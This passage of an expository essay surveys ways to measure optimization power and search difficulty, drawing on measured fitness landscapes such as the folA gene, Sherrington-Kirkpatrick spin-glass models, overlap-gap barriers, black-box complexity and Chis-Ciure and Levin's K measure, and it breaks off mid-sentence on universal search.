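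They focus on *semismooth* landscapes, which have no reciprocal sign epistasis. These have a single peak, and so does every smaller landscape made by fixing some of the bits. From any starting string, some uphill path reaches the peak in at most *n* steps, and every method that keeps climbing will eventually get there. But for many popular methods, including steepest ascent and random ascent (which picks any improving move at random), researchers have constructed semismooth landscapes that the method can't climb efficiently. Specialists generally believe that such landscapes exist for every local search method.

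Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez then look for landscapes that suit many search methods. In the landscapes they call *conditionally smooth*, the bits have an order of dependence, which means roughly that once the earlier bits have settled, a later bit has one better setting whatever the remaining bits are. They prove that random ascent, simulated annealing (which sometimes accepts a worse candidate) and several other methods climb all such landscapes in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

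Steepest ascent needs exponentially many steps on some single-peaked landscapes. It did much better than a gentler rule on the three-bit example, so neither rule is better on every single-peaked landscape. Even when the number of peaks, the neighbourhood and the existence of a short path are the same, the rule for choosing among uphill moves can determine whether the climb is quick or extremely slow.

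Srivastava and colleagues cite a constructed landscape with only 120 positions in which a greedy climber taking one step per second would need longer than the time since the Big Bang to reach the peak. They warn against drawing conclusions about evolution from this, because nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature and the models greatly simplify how populations evolve. For measuring optimization power, a constructed case is enough to show that counting the peaks where a climb can end does not measure how long the climb takes.

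### A measured landscape: the *folA* gene

Biologists have argued about ruggedness for almost a century. Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, expected them to have so many local peaks that evolving populations would rarely reach the highest one. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) explains the rival view, associated with Ronald Fisher, that most candidate peaks are saddles, where at least one direction still leads uphill.

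Early measurements covered very few variants. One experiment that Srivastava and colleagues describe tested all 32 combinations of five mutations in an antibiotic-resistance gene. Of the 120 orders in which bacteria could acquire these mutations, only 18 raised resistance at every step.

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) worked on a much larger scale, editing nine DNA letters in *folA*, an *E. coli* gene that encodes an enzyme blocked by the antibiotic trimethoprim. Nine positions with four possible letters each give 262,144 variants. The researchers grew the bacteria with the drug and measured the fitness of 261,382 of these variants.

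The enzyme didn't work in about 93 per cent of the variants. The analysis therefore covered a connected part of the landscape with 135,178 variants, made up of nearly all the working ones and their non-working neighbours. This part had 514 peaks, most of them less fit than the ordinary gene. Only 74 were high, with at least 100 times the ordinary gene's resistance to the drug.

Papkou and colleagues then simulated a million climbs from random variants, and 76.5 per cent ended on a high peak. The median high peak could be reached by uphill paths from 69 per cent of the variants, while the median low peak could be reached from only 28 variants. The shortest uphill path to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, only slightly more than the 6.06 it would have averaged if every direct route had been open.

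Chemistry explains much of this. All the high peaks have one of two similar amino acids at a key position in the enzyme, and most successful climbs began with a change to one of them. That single change gives a large advantage and leads into a region that the high peaks share. Chance largely determined which of these peaks a population reached, since 1,000 climbs from one starting variant typically ended on about 30 different peaks.

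### How far the result extends

Li and Zhang repeated the simulation and got 76.4 per cent. When they analysed the whole landscape instead of the connected part, they found 4,055 peaks, and 69.1 per cent of climbs reached the highest 14 per cent of them.

The landscape is rugged but far from random. It has 514 peaks, but when Li and Zhang shuffled the values in the connected part, they got 5,913 on average, or 1,487 if they shuffled only the working variants. This corrected Papkou and colleagues' claim that the landscape had about as many peaks as a fully random one. Their estimate used the chance that a random variant is a peak, which is 1 in 28 when each variant has 27 neighbours, but a working variant with many non-working neighbours is much more likely than that to be a peak.

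Across six measured landscapes, the share of climbs that reached the top 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 per cent. Higher peaks had larger basins in all six. This relation was strongest for a fluorescent protein, but its high peaks were the hardest to reach. So large basins around high peaks don't explain the *folA* result by themselves.

Li and Zhang also compared each landscape with a model that adds random noise to a smooth slope. At the same ruggedness, the real landscapes were generally no easier to climb than the model and sometimes harder. They conclude that the *folA* result isn't surprising for a landscape of that size and ruggedness, and that a climber's chances depend mainly on ruggedness.

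The two studies make different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Li and Zhang mostly vary the noise within one model, where more noise both adds peaks and weakens the slope. Srivastava and colleagues compare models whose peaks are arranged differently.

By number of peaks, a newer experiment supports the second view. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, measured how strongly short DNA sequences let three proteins switch a gene off. Each landscape contains more than 30,000 sequences and over 2,000 peaks, about as many as when the researchers shuffled the values among the sequences. Only 10 to 15 per cent of simulated climbs reached a peak stronger than the natural sequence, and the share was about a third as large on the shuffled landscapes. Shuffling preserved the sequences,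 the values and roughly the number of peaks, so the difference must come from how the values were arranged around those peaks. The experiment lacks reliable data for between a third and a half of all possible sequences, so its peak counts are less certain than those for *folA*.

Westmann and colleagues also simulated populations of only 100 individuals, in which harmful mutations sometimes spread by chance. About 20 per cent of these populations reached a high peak, a larger share than when harmful mutations could not spread on the same terrain.

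The best variant can even become easier to reach as a landscape becomes more rugged. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* compares parts of an antibody landscape before and after a single mutation at one influential site. The mutation makes the rest of the landscape more rugged but the best variant more accessible.

### What a measure of power would need to record

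Srivastava and colleagues define *reachability* as the probability that a climb from stated starting conditions ends at a given point. They propose judging landscapes by where evolving populations end up instead of by the terrain's shape. A power measure that took David's objection into account would need much the same information: the values of the outcomes, the searcher's possible moves and their probabilities, its rule for accepting a move, where it starts and how many evaluations it may make. If any of these is left out, two cases can have the same description but very different results.

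It would also need to specify which level counts as success. On the ten-pair landscape, the hill climber rarely reaches the best string, but it typically ends with about half the pairs at 11, which scores 7.8 bits, compared with 4 to 6 bits on the shuffled OneMax. The ten-pair landscape is therefore very hard for this climber if only the best string counts, but fairly easy if the average score counts. Li and Zhang tested several levels for this reason, from the single highest peak to the top quarter.

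With all this information, one can calculate the probability of every final outcome and average the optimization power over them. The result depends on both the searcher and the landscape. For *folA*, this required measuring 261,382 variants and simulating a million climbs, on a space that is tiny compared with that of a whole gene. Terrain statistics require less measurement or computation because they ignore most of the space or most of the searcher's behaviour, but the examples above differ in what these statistics leave out.

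## Random landscapes where the same level is easy or out of reach

For *folA*, biologists had to measure the landscape one variant at a time. When a known random process generates the values, mathematicians can calculate how many outcomes reach a given level, and sometimes prove how hard it is to find one. We can therefore test David's objection by giving every outcome's value the same probability distribution in two landscapes, changing only how closely the values of similar outcomes are related, and comparing how hard it is to reach the same level.

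### Two landscapes with the same bell curve

Both landscapes have *n* variables, each set to +1 or −1, which gives 2ⁿ states. One move flips one variable, and states with higher values are better.

In the *random energy model*, the value of each state is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *n*. This is the disordered extreme of the NK model.

The *Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, which two physicists proposed in 1975 to study disordered magnets, builds the value of a state σ from pairs of variables:

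*H*(σ) = Σ *J*ᵢⱼ σᵢσⱼ, summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

A host seats *n* guests at two tables. σᵢ records the table of guest *i*, and each pair of guests *i* and *j* adds *J*ᵢⱼ to the seating's score if they sit together and subtracts it if they sit apart. The *J*ᵢⱼ are random and can be negative. Ann may like Bob and Bob may like Carl while Ann and Carl dislike each other, so no seating pleases everyone.

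There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If each *J*ᵢⱼ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2/(*n* − 1), the variances add up to *n*, so each state's value has the same distribution as in the random energy model. Most papers on the model use about half this variance, so the levels below are √2 times the published ones.

The two landscapes differ in how closely the values of neighbouring states are correlated. Moving one guest affects only the pairs that include that guest, so with 100 variables the correlation is 0.96, compared with zero in the random energy model.

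### The score for reaching 0.7*n*

The average share of states with a value of at least 0.7*n* is the same in both models and shrinks roughly like *e* to the power of −0.245*n*. For 100 variables, this factor alone gives 35 bits. A value of 70 is seven standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable is that high about once in 780 billion draws, so the exact calculation gives 39.5 bits.

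An average over random landscapes can mislead if a few landscapes have an enormous number of good states and the rest have hardly any. In the random energy model, independence rules this out at this level. For the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, ruling it out requires a theorem about sums that weight each state by *e* to the power of β times its value, so that a larger β favours better states. When β is below 1 on the papers' scale, the typical sum grows at the same rate as the average sum. *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model* (2026) describes this property, called replica symmetry, as established. At β = 1, the states that contribute most have values near *n*/√2, or 0.707*n* on the scale used here.

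So 0.7*n* is just inside the range where the average is typical. The theorem concerns growth rates, so the score in a particular landscape with 100 variables can still differ from 39.5 by one or two bits. Comparing the two models near the top would be unfair, because the best state has a value of about 1.177*n* in the random energy model but only about 1.079*n* in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model.

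### What it costs to get there

The values in the random energy model are independent, so no search method can beat blind search. With 100 variables, finding a value of 70 takes about 780 billion evaluations on average. A hill climber gets stuck at a value of around 25.

In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, a single pass through the variables is usually enough. The searcher sets them one at a time, adding up each new variable's interactions with those already set and choosing the sign that makes the sum positive. When *k* variables are already set, the sum has standard deviation √(2*k*/(*n* − 1)), and the average gain is √(2/π) times that. The gains add up to about 0.752*n* in large systems. With 100 variables, the average total is 75, and the total exceeds 70 in about four landscapes in five.

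This searcher looks at individual interactions, but it can get the same information by evaluating whole states, using at most four evaluations per variable. It tries both signs of the new variable, flips all the other unset variables, and tries both signs again. Combining the results cancels the effects of the unset variables. The search takes at most 400 evaluations, compared with 780 billion, for a result with the same expected tail fraction.

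Hill climbing does better still, although the landscape has a huge number of peaks. In *Local optima of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*, Addario-Berry, Devroye and colleagues (2017) show that the expected number of local optima grows like *e* to the power of 0.199*n*, which is hundreds of millions for 100 variables. They also find that a typical local optimum has a value of about 0.716*n*, slightly above the level in question. They cite a proof that the number of moves hill climbing makes before it stops grows only polynomially with *n*, but warn that the peak it reaches need not be typical.

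Simulations suggest that it is much better than typical. *Quenches in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Erba, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) ran three climbers on systems of up to 40,000 variables and extrapolated the results to infinite size. One climber was greedy, one was random, and one was reluctant, always taking the smallest available improvement. The table also includes a method that *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) uses for comparison. This method solves an easier problem, in which the variables can be any real numbers with a fixed sum of squares, and then keeps only their signs.

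| Method | Level in large systems |
|---|---|
| Typical local optimum | 0.716*n* |
| Setting each variable once | 0.752*n* |
| Solving with real numbers, then keeping the signs | 0.900*n* |
| Greedy climber | 1.022*n* |
| Random climber | 1.027*n* |
| Reluctant climber | about 1.08*n* |
| Best state | 1.079*n* |

The reluctant climber appears to approach the best possible level, though it needs many more moves than the greedy climber. Earlier studies estimated that it would reach a lower level, but they used systems of at most 1,000 variables. Erba and colleagues present their finding as a numerical result that still needs a proof, and they could do only 64 runs at their largest size.

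The weakness of this comparison is that the difference in difficulty could come only from the length of the descriptions. With 100 variables, describing a random energy landscape takes a table of 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated values, while describing a Sherrington-Kirkpatrick landscape takes 4,950 interactions. Montanari calls the random energy model somewhat unnatural as an optimization problem for this reason.

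### Turning correlation up and down

The *continuous random energy model* allows correlations to vary gradually. Its variables have a fixed order, and the values of two states are more closely related the more variables they share before first differing. A function *A*(*t*) gives the share of the variance determined by the first fraction *t* of the variables. Addario-Berry and Maillard (2018) show in *The algorithmic hardness threshold for continuous random energy models* that *A* alone determines a threshold value. They give a linear-time algorithm that finds states with values arbitrarily close to the threshold from below, and prove that finding states above it is hard.

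Two cases show how the threshold can fall on either side of 0.7*n*. In one, the first half of the variables has no effect on the value and the rest build it up evenly. A searcher can set the first half arbitrarily, then choose good settings for the second half one small block at a time. The best of the 2 to the power of *n*/2 completions has a value near 0.833*n*, and the searcher can come close to it.

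Now suppose that only the last quarter has any effect. Each beginning has just 2 to the power *n*/4 completions, and the best of them is usually near 0.589*n*. To reach 0.7*n*, the searcher has to try many beginnings, which all look alike until it evaluates their completions. The number of beginnings it must try grows like *e* to the power 0.072*n*.

In both cases each state's value is normal with variance *n*, and the best value is near 1.177*n*. The threshold crosses 0.7*n* when only about the last 35 per cent of the variables matter. Ho (2023), in *Sampling from the Gibbs measure of the continuous random energy model*, studies a related task, drawing states at random with a preference for high values. This sampling task is easy however strong the preference if *A* is concave, meaning that later variables never matter more than earlier ones. Otherwise, it becomes hard for a large class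 of algorithms once the preference is strong enough.

These models address the concern about long descriptions because they all assign values to an exponentially long list of states. Only the correlations differ between the easy and hard cases.

### Good solutions with nothing in between

Many other random problems have outcomes that certainly exist but that nobody knows how to find efficiently. A standard example is finding the largest independent set in a network, which is the largest group of nodes with no direct links between them. In a large random network where each node has *d* links on average, this set contains about 2 ln *d*/*d* of the nodes when *d* is large. The known efficient algorithms only find sets about half that size.

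In *The Overlap Gap Property*, Gamarnik (2021) explains barriers like this one by the distances between good solutions. A problem has an *overlap gap* if any two solutions above some level are either close together or far apart, with no pairs at intermediate distances.

For independent sets, one can find the gap by counting. Let us measure size so that the best sets have size 2 and known algorithms reach 1. The expected number of pairs of sets that each have size α and share a part of size *x* grows without limit or shrinks to zero according to the sign of

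*x*²/2 − *x* + 2α − α²

For α = 1.8, this is negative when *x* lies between 0.47 and 1.53. Two sets of this size therefore share either less than 26 per cent of their members or more than 85 per cent.

The gap stops any algorithm whose output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly. The proof takes one random network and redraws its possible links one at a time until nothing of the original remains. Suppose the algorithm finds a set of size 1.8 in every network along the way. The first and last sets have little in common, because the first and last networks are unrelated. The output changes only a little at each step, so at some step it must share an intermediate amount with the first set. But the gap also holds between good sets from any two networks in the sequence, so no such set exists. The algorithm must therefore fail on at least one network in the sequence, even though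 each network taken alone is an ordinary random network.

Comparing two sets shows a gap in their possible overlaps only above α ≈ 1.71, or 85 per cent of the optimum. Gamarnik describes later proofs that compared many sets at once. For any α above 1, a large enough number of sets can't all overlap one another by an intermediate amount. This lowers the barrier to half the optimum, where the known algorithms stop.

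Another of Gamarnik's examples, dividing *N* random numbers into two groups with sums as nearly equal as possible, translates directly into bits. The best of the 2ᴺ divisions scores about *N* bits, while the score of the best known efficient method, which Karmarkar and Karp published in 1982, grows only like the square of log *N*. Any two different divisions that score more than *N*/2 bits are far apart. At three-quarters of *N* bits, for example, they place at least 11 per cent of the numbers in different groups. Comparing more divisions at once extends the barrier to every score that is a fixed fraction of *N*, and further down to about √(*N* log *N*) bits. Below that, nobody has a convincing prediction of whether the problem is hard.

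Yudkowsky argued that a space has structure only relative to a way of searching it. The overlap gap weakens this argument because the proof rules out every sufficiently stable algorithm at once, without reference to moves or neighbours. The result still depends on a measure of distance between solutions and a limit on how abruptly the algorithm's output can change with its input.

### Why the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model has no such barrier

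Montanari's paper presents an algorithm that gets within any chosen fraction ε of the best value in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, with probability approaching 1 as *n* grows. Its running time is *C*(ε)*n*², where *C*(ε) depends only on ε. The algorithm treats the variables as real numbers and adjusts them in many small steps, each calculated from the interactions and nearly at right angles to the earlier ones. It then rounds every variable to +1 or −1.

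This works only for random interactions. Under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value when an adversary chooses the interactions.

Montanari also assumed that the model has no gap, which means that if we draw two states at random with a strong preference for high values, their similarity can fall anywhere in an interval that starts at zero. Physicists had believed this for decades, but nobody had proved it when he published.

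In 2026 several papers claimed a proof. *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Lopatto, 2026) covers every β above 1. Chen states in *FRSB in the SK spin glass* (2026) that this verifies Montanari's assumption and extends the result to the very best states, where pairs exist at every degree of similarity from zero to near-identity. Chen discloses that ChatGPT 5.6 produced the arguments and that he checked them. A proof-checking program has also verified the main theorems, but it took seven background results as given.

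Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model*, are more cautious, describing such proofs as claims and keeping the property as a hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, they reduce the work to about *n*²/ε operations, provided that *n* is large enough for the accuracy wanted. This count leaves out the work of computing some functions that are the same for every instance. The improvement matters because Montanari's *C*(ε) could be extremely large. An earlier analysis they cite could bound it only by an expression that grows exponentially in 1/ε⁴.

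### A threshold between easy and hard levels

In some variants of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, the variables interact in groups of three or more. Each state's value can still be normally distributed with variance *n*, but larger groups make the values of neighbouring states less alike, and as the groups grow the model approaches the random energy model. Gamarnik reports that some of these variants do have a gap, and that algorithms similar to Montanari's then stop short of the best value.

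Huang and Sellke proved in *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Optimizing Mean Field Spin Glasses* (2021) that, for a broad family of such models, this stopping point is a real limit for *Lipschitz* algorithms. The output of a Lipschitz algorithm changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the interactions.

*Optimization of random cost functions and statistical physics* (2024) sketches the geometry behind the proof. Suppose we run a Lipschitz algorithm on many related inputs, arranged like a family tree so that some pairs share most of their interactions and others only a few. The outputs then form a tree of good states that branches at every degree of similarity. The threshold is the highest level at which the landscape contains such trees. States exist above it, but they are too scattered to form such a tree.

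### Where the gap gives the wrong answer

Each of these barriers applies only to particular classes of algorithms. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems* (2020) covers Boolean circuits, algorithms that compute their output with low-degree polynomials, and Langevin dynamics, a kind of noisy hill climbing. Gamarnik notes that the argument for Langevin dynamics works only for running times proportional to *n*. He thinks it plausible that exponentially long runs are necessary, but this is a conjecture.

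Systems of parity equations show why the restriction to classes matters. Each equation fixes whether the sum of a few 0-or-1 variables is even or odd. With 90 independent equations on 100 variables, exactly one assignment in 2⁹⁰ satisfies them all, so a solution scores 90 bits. When each equation contains three random variables, large systems with this ratio of equations to variables have an overlap gap. Yet Gaussian elimination, which repeatedly solves one equation for a variable and substitutes the result into the others, finds a solution in at most about a million elementary steps.

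Elimination avoids the barrier because it is unstable. For example, if the equations set each variable in a chain equal to the next, changing the first variable changes all the others. The method also depends on exact algebra and fails if even a small share of the equations are wrong. Parity equations may therefore seem to be a special case.

*Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) makes that harder to do. One of its examples is the shortest path between two points in a random network, which ordinary route-finding methods find quickly without any such algebra. Two nearly shortest paths can still be either almost the same or almost entirely different.

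If we look only at typical solutions, we can also see a gap where there is none. Gamarnik's example is the binary perceptron, a problem in which the variables must keep many random sums within fixed limits. Almost every solution is far from all the others, but algorithms appear to succeed when there are few enough constraints. They probably find rare solutions that have others nearby. A searcher needs only one good outcome, so an accurate description of typical good outcomes can still mislead us about the difficulty of finding one.

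The evidence is stronger that models without an overlap gap are easy. Gamarnik wrote in 2021 that he knew of none that seemed hard.

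## Measures that count the cost of the search

The barriers in random landscapes concern how many steps a searcher needs, but the formula for optimization power doesn't count steps. A program that checks every outcome and prints the best one therefore gets the highest possible score. In *How to measure optimisation power*, an online discussion started by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, a commenter objected to a measure that scores such a mindless method so highly.

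### Deadlines

Armstrong replied that the outcome already reflects limits on resources. An exhaustive search gets the maximum score only if there is time to finish it. Suppose people will destroy an AI in a year unless it has produced something by then. If it spends the year on an exhaustive search that would take centuries, it achieves nothing and scores zero.

The commenter accepted that one can build limits into the environment, but answered that they usually belong partly to the agent and that somebody has to state them. Otherwise, an exhaustive search gets a different score after ten minutes than after ten years. In a large enough space without ties, a searcher that returns the best outcome found so far gains about one bit each time the number of evaluations doubles. Ten years is about 526,000 times as long as ten minutes, so the longer search scores about 19 bits more with the same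 program.

Armstrong answered by attaching the score to a whole system, including its code, its hardware and the power available to it. He said the definition fails only for someone who wants the optimization power of an algorithm by itself. This is consistent, but it mixes the searcher with its circumstances. A system's owner can raise its score by buying a faster computer, without improving how the system searches.

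Another commenter in the thread described two tasks that a deadline doesn't separate. In a 100-bit version, the first task is to find the number *y* for which *x* + *y* = *z*, given *x* and *z* and ignoring any carry past the hundredth bit. The second is to find the only list of 100 true-or-false settings that makes a logical formula true. A random answer to either task has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right, so success scores 100 bits. A desk calculator can do the first task immediately, but nobody knows a method for the second that is fast on every formula. A machine that solved every such formula quickly would meet the same deadlines as the calculator and get the same score.

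### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky left such differences to his separate measure of intelligence. The day after he published the full definition of optimization power, he called intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization". This definition excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives but not dams. A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* gives two ways to measure efficiency, dividing optimization power either by the resources needed or by the amount of optimization already done on the system.

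The first version gives odd results if taken literally. The hill climber finds the best string on 20-bit OneMax in about 59 evaluations, or 0.34 bits per evaluation. A searcher that evaluates one random string and stops scores about 1.2 bits on average, so by this measure a single guess is more than three times as efficient as a successful climb. The first bits take few evaluations, but blind search has to double its evaluations for each further bit, so its ratio falls the longer it continues. Dividing bits by evaluations makes sense for comparing searchers that reach the same level, but then the bits cancel and only the number of evaluations matters.

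The second version prevents a different kind of cheating by also counting the programmer's work. Without this, a program that immediately prints the best string would score 20 bits for one evaluation, because its programmer already did the search. But the count has no obvious stopping point, since the programmer's own abilities came from teachers and natural selection.

What counts as a resource also depends on the goal. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* argued that something is a resource only if spending it means giving up another use for it. Efficiency therefore matters for intermediate goals, where savings can go towards something else, but not for an agent's ultimate goal taken as a whole, since there is nothing else to save for.

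In a comment on MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, Richard Kennaway asked whether the measure should be a rate, in bits per second. He then objected that a rate is proportional to clock speed, and speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold doesn't make it intelligent. Total bits are less sensitive to speed, at least for blind search, where a billionfold speed-up adds only about 30 bits in the same time. Counting evaluations instead of seconds removes the dependence on clock speed.

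### Expected evaluations

Researchers in the theory of randomized search therefore fix a target and count the evaluations needed to reach it. Carola Doerr defines the running time *T*(*A*, *f*) of a searcher *A* on a problem *f* as the number of evaluations up to and including the first one that hits a best outcome. Since *T* usually varies from run to run, the standard measure is its average. The figures of 59 evaluations for OneMax and 200 for LeadingOnes are such averages.

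An average is uninformative when some runs never succeed. On Trap, the hill climber nearly always gets stuck permanently, so its expected number of evaluations is infinite, although it needs only about 59 to reach a result worth 19 bits. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, discuss the same problem for systems that usually finish quickly but occasionally run forever. They propose stopping each run after *t* steps and starting again. If *F*(*t*) is the probability of success within *t* steps, the expected total number of steps is at most *t*/*F*(*t*), and the measure uses the *t* that minimizes this bound. A searcher that doesn't know the best cutoff can follow a standard schedule of restarts, which increases the expected number of steps by only a logarithmic factor.

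The best cutoff for the hill climber on Trap is one or two evaluations, and the search then takes about 1.05 million evaluations. But a climber that restarts this early never climbs, so it is doing blind search with repeats. If it restarts only when stuck, the search takes about 31 million evaluations. The same rule for choosing moves can therefore take a million evaluations, 31 million or infinitely many, depending on what the searcher does after a failure.

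### The best possible searcher for a class

An expected running time describes a searcher and a problem together. To describe the problem alone, one can ask how well the best possible searcher would do. Since some searcher solves any single known problem in one evaluation, *black-box complexity*, which Droste, Jansen and Wegener introduced, applies to a class of problems *𝓕*:

complexity of *𝓕* = min over searchers *A* of [ max over problems *f* in *𝓕* of the expected *T*(*A*, *f*) ]

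The searcher knows the class but not which member it faces, and it can learn only by evaluating candidates. In the class built from OneMax, each member has its own hidden string, and a candidate's value is the number of positions where it matches that string. The other three problems generalize in the same way.

Doerr's survey gives a simple lower bound. If any of *N* outcomes could be the single best one, and an evaluation can return at most *k* different values, the complexity is at least log_*k* *N*, rounded up, minus one. Roughly, the searcher needs log₂ *N* bits to identify the best outcome, and each evaluation supplies at most log₂ *k* of them. In these classes log₂ *N* is 20, the same as the optimization power of the best string. The number of evaluations needed to find that string depends on how many of the 20 bits each one supplies.

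If the hidden string is equally likely to be any of the 1,048,576 strings, the first answer gives an average of 3.2 bits of information about it on OneMax, 2 bits on LeadingOnes and about 0.00002 bits on Needle, where the answer is almost certain to be 0.

| Class, with a hidden best string of 20 bits | First answer | Best possible searcher | Hill climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | 3.2 bits | Between 4 and 21 evaluations | About 59 |
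| LeadingOnes | 2 bits | Between 4 and 21 | About 200 |
| Trap | 3.2 bits | Between 4 and 22 | About 31 million, restarting when stuck |
| Needle | 0.00002 bits | 524,288.5 | About 1.1 million |

The lower figure of 4 comes from the bound. The upper figures come from the searcher that flips each bit once and undoes any flip that makes the result worse. On Trap, this searcher needs one more evaluation, in which it flips all the bits.

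Blind search without repeats is the best searcher for Needle, which can be proved with Yao's principle. When the needle's position is random, every deterministic searcher averages at least 524,288.5 evaluations, so no randomized searcher can guarantee a lower average for every position.

So the hill climber struggles on Trap because of how it searches, since another searcher needs at most 22 evaluations, while Needle is hard for every searcher. Once we fix the class and what an evaluation returns, the number of evaluations the best searcher needs doesn't depend on the choice of neighbourhood. This is a good answer to the dispute between David and Yudkowsky over whether difficulty belongs to the space.

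This measure still depends on the class of problems. The LeadingOnes figures assume that the searcher knows the order in which positions count. If the order is hidden too, flipping bits from left to right no longer works, but the hill climber still needs about *n*²/2 evaluations for strings of *n* bits. *Black-Box Complexity* (2012) shows that the best searcher for this larger class needs fewer than order *n* log *n* evaluations. A very small class is easy however rugged its landscapes are. For a class of three problems, the best searcher never needs more than two evaluations on average, because it can try the best outcome of each problem in random order.

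The best searcher may be impractical. The complexity of OneMax grows only like *n*/log *n*, compared with *n* log *n* for most classic evolutionary algorithms, but *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* describes the searcher that achieves this as highly artificial. It works somewhat like a player of the board game Mastermind, using the answers to work out which hidden strings remain possible.

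This measure does not count such deductions, however long they take. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group of nodes in a network that are all directly linked to one another. A searcher can test each pair of nodes to learn the whole network, compute the answer without further evaluations, and then submit it. For 100 nodes, this takes at most 4,951 evaluations. Yet the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of nodes.

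Droste, Jansen and Wegener suggested limiting the computation between evaluations. Doerr prefers not to, partly because it would mix two measures of effort. Other versions limit the searcher's memory, or give it only the ranking of candidates, which is the only information in a preference ordering. One version lets the searcher create a new candidate only by altering one earlier candidate, in a way that treats all positions and both bit values alike. Under that restriction a problem can take on the order of *n* log *n* evaluations even if the best string is known in advance, because the searcher still has to reach it by altering earlier candidates. The difference between the restricted and unrestricted complexity shows how many extra evaluations a particular limitation requires.

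### Speed-up over blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, want to compare searchers as different as single cells and brains, so they use chance as the common standard. They describe a *problem space* by five things: the possible states, including starting states and goals; the moves between states, each with a cost; the moves that are impossible in a given state; an evaluation of how good each state is; and a horizon, or how many steps ahead the searcher looks. Their measure of intelligence is

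*K* = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_agent is the average cost for the agent to reach a goal and τ_blind is the average cost for a random walk with the same moves and the same constraints. A *K* of 0 means that the agent does no better than chance, and each further point means a tenfold saving. One point equals about 3.3 bits. Active information compares two chances of success, while *K* compares two costs.

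Chis-Ciure and Levin's first case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food. It takes around 100 seconds to cover 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. They estimate the time a random walk would take as the square of the distance divided by a measured rate of random movement, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. *K* is therefore about 2.2 to 2.3. They note that another standard formula would halve the random walk's time and lower *K* to between 1.9 and 2.0.

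The distance affects *K* more than the formula does. A random walk takes 100 times as long to go ten times as far, while an amoeba moving steadily towards its food takes only ten times as long. If the amoeba could still follow the trail over a millimetre, its *K* would be one point higher, even though it would be doing nothing new. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that dividing by the random walk's cost corrects for the difficulty of the task, but here it gives the amoeba a higher score just for travelling further.

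Their second case is a flatworm whose head degenerates in water containing barium chloride. Within 37 days the worm grows a new head that tolerates the chemical, and the activity of about 2,700 of its gene transcripts has changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right ten of these, out of 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If each of 100,000 stem cells tried one new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. Comparing this with 37 days gives a *K* of about 21.

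They call this estimate conservative because they leave out many genes and regulatory steps, but they also assume, without giving evidence, that exactly one combination works. If a million combinations worked, *K* would fall by about six. If the worm needed the right three transcripts instead of ten, *K* would be about 3. Choosing the ten from all 138,026 annotated coding sequences would raise *K* to about 38. Like optimization power, *K* depends mostly on which possibilities the analyst lists and how many of them count as good.

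Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that *K* is only as good as its model of blind search. For a small circuit in the brain, they write, the random walk could be over connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes, and each choice would change *K*. They consider it an advantage that researchers must state such choices to use the measure.

The list of possibilities isn't in dispute for the 20-bit problems, so we can use them to see what *K* measures without that difficulty. The table compares the hill climber with two kinds of blind search.

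| Problem | *K* against blind search without repeats | *K* against a random walk |
|---|---|---|
| OneMax | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| LeadingOnes | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Needle | −0.3 | 0 |
| Trap, restarting when stuck | −1.8 | −1.4 |

On Needle, the hill climber's *K* against a random walk is exactly 0, because the climber has no slope to follow and so walks randomly. Against blind search without repeats, no searcher can score above 0 on the Needle class. The same climber scores 3.9 on OneMax with 20-bit strings and 9.6 with 40-bit strings. Its rule is the same each time, so the differences in its *K* come from changes in the slope.

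Black-box complexity offers a way to separate the two. For a class of problems,

log(blind / searcher) = log(blind / best) + log(best / searcher)

where each word stands for the expected cost. The first term on the right says how much the structure of the class can help anyone. The second is zero for the best searcher and negative for every other. Against blind search without repeats, the first term for OneMax is between 4.4 and 5.1, so the hill climber's 3.9 is between 0.4 and 1.2 short of the maximum. On Needle the first term is 0 and the climber falls short by 0.3. On Trap the first term is at least 4.4, and the climber falls short by more than 6. The climber therefore comes closest to the ideal on Needle, where it achieves nothing beyond chance. That is an accurate description, but it isn't what most people mean by skill, since almost any method does about as well there.

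### Universal search

Black-box complexity requires a class and ignores computing time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin (not the biologist who proposed *K*) described a searcher that needs no class of problems and counts every step of computation, provided that there is a way to check answers. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives longer programs less time, halving the share for each additional bit of length. A checker tests what each program prints. If some program *A* of length ℓ(*A*) bits solves the problem in time *T*_A, then, in the form that Achille and Soatto give, universal search solves it in a time

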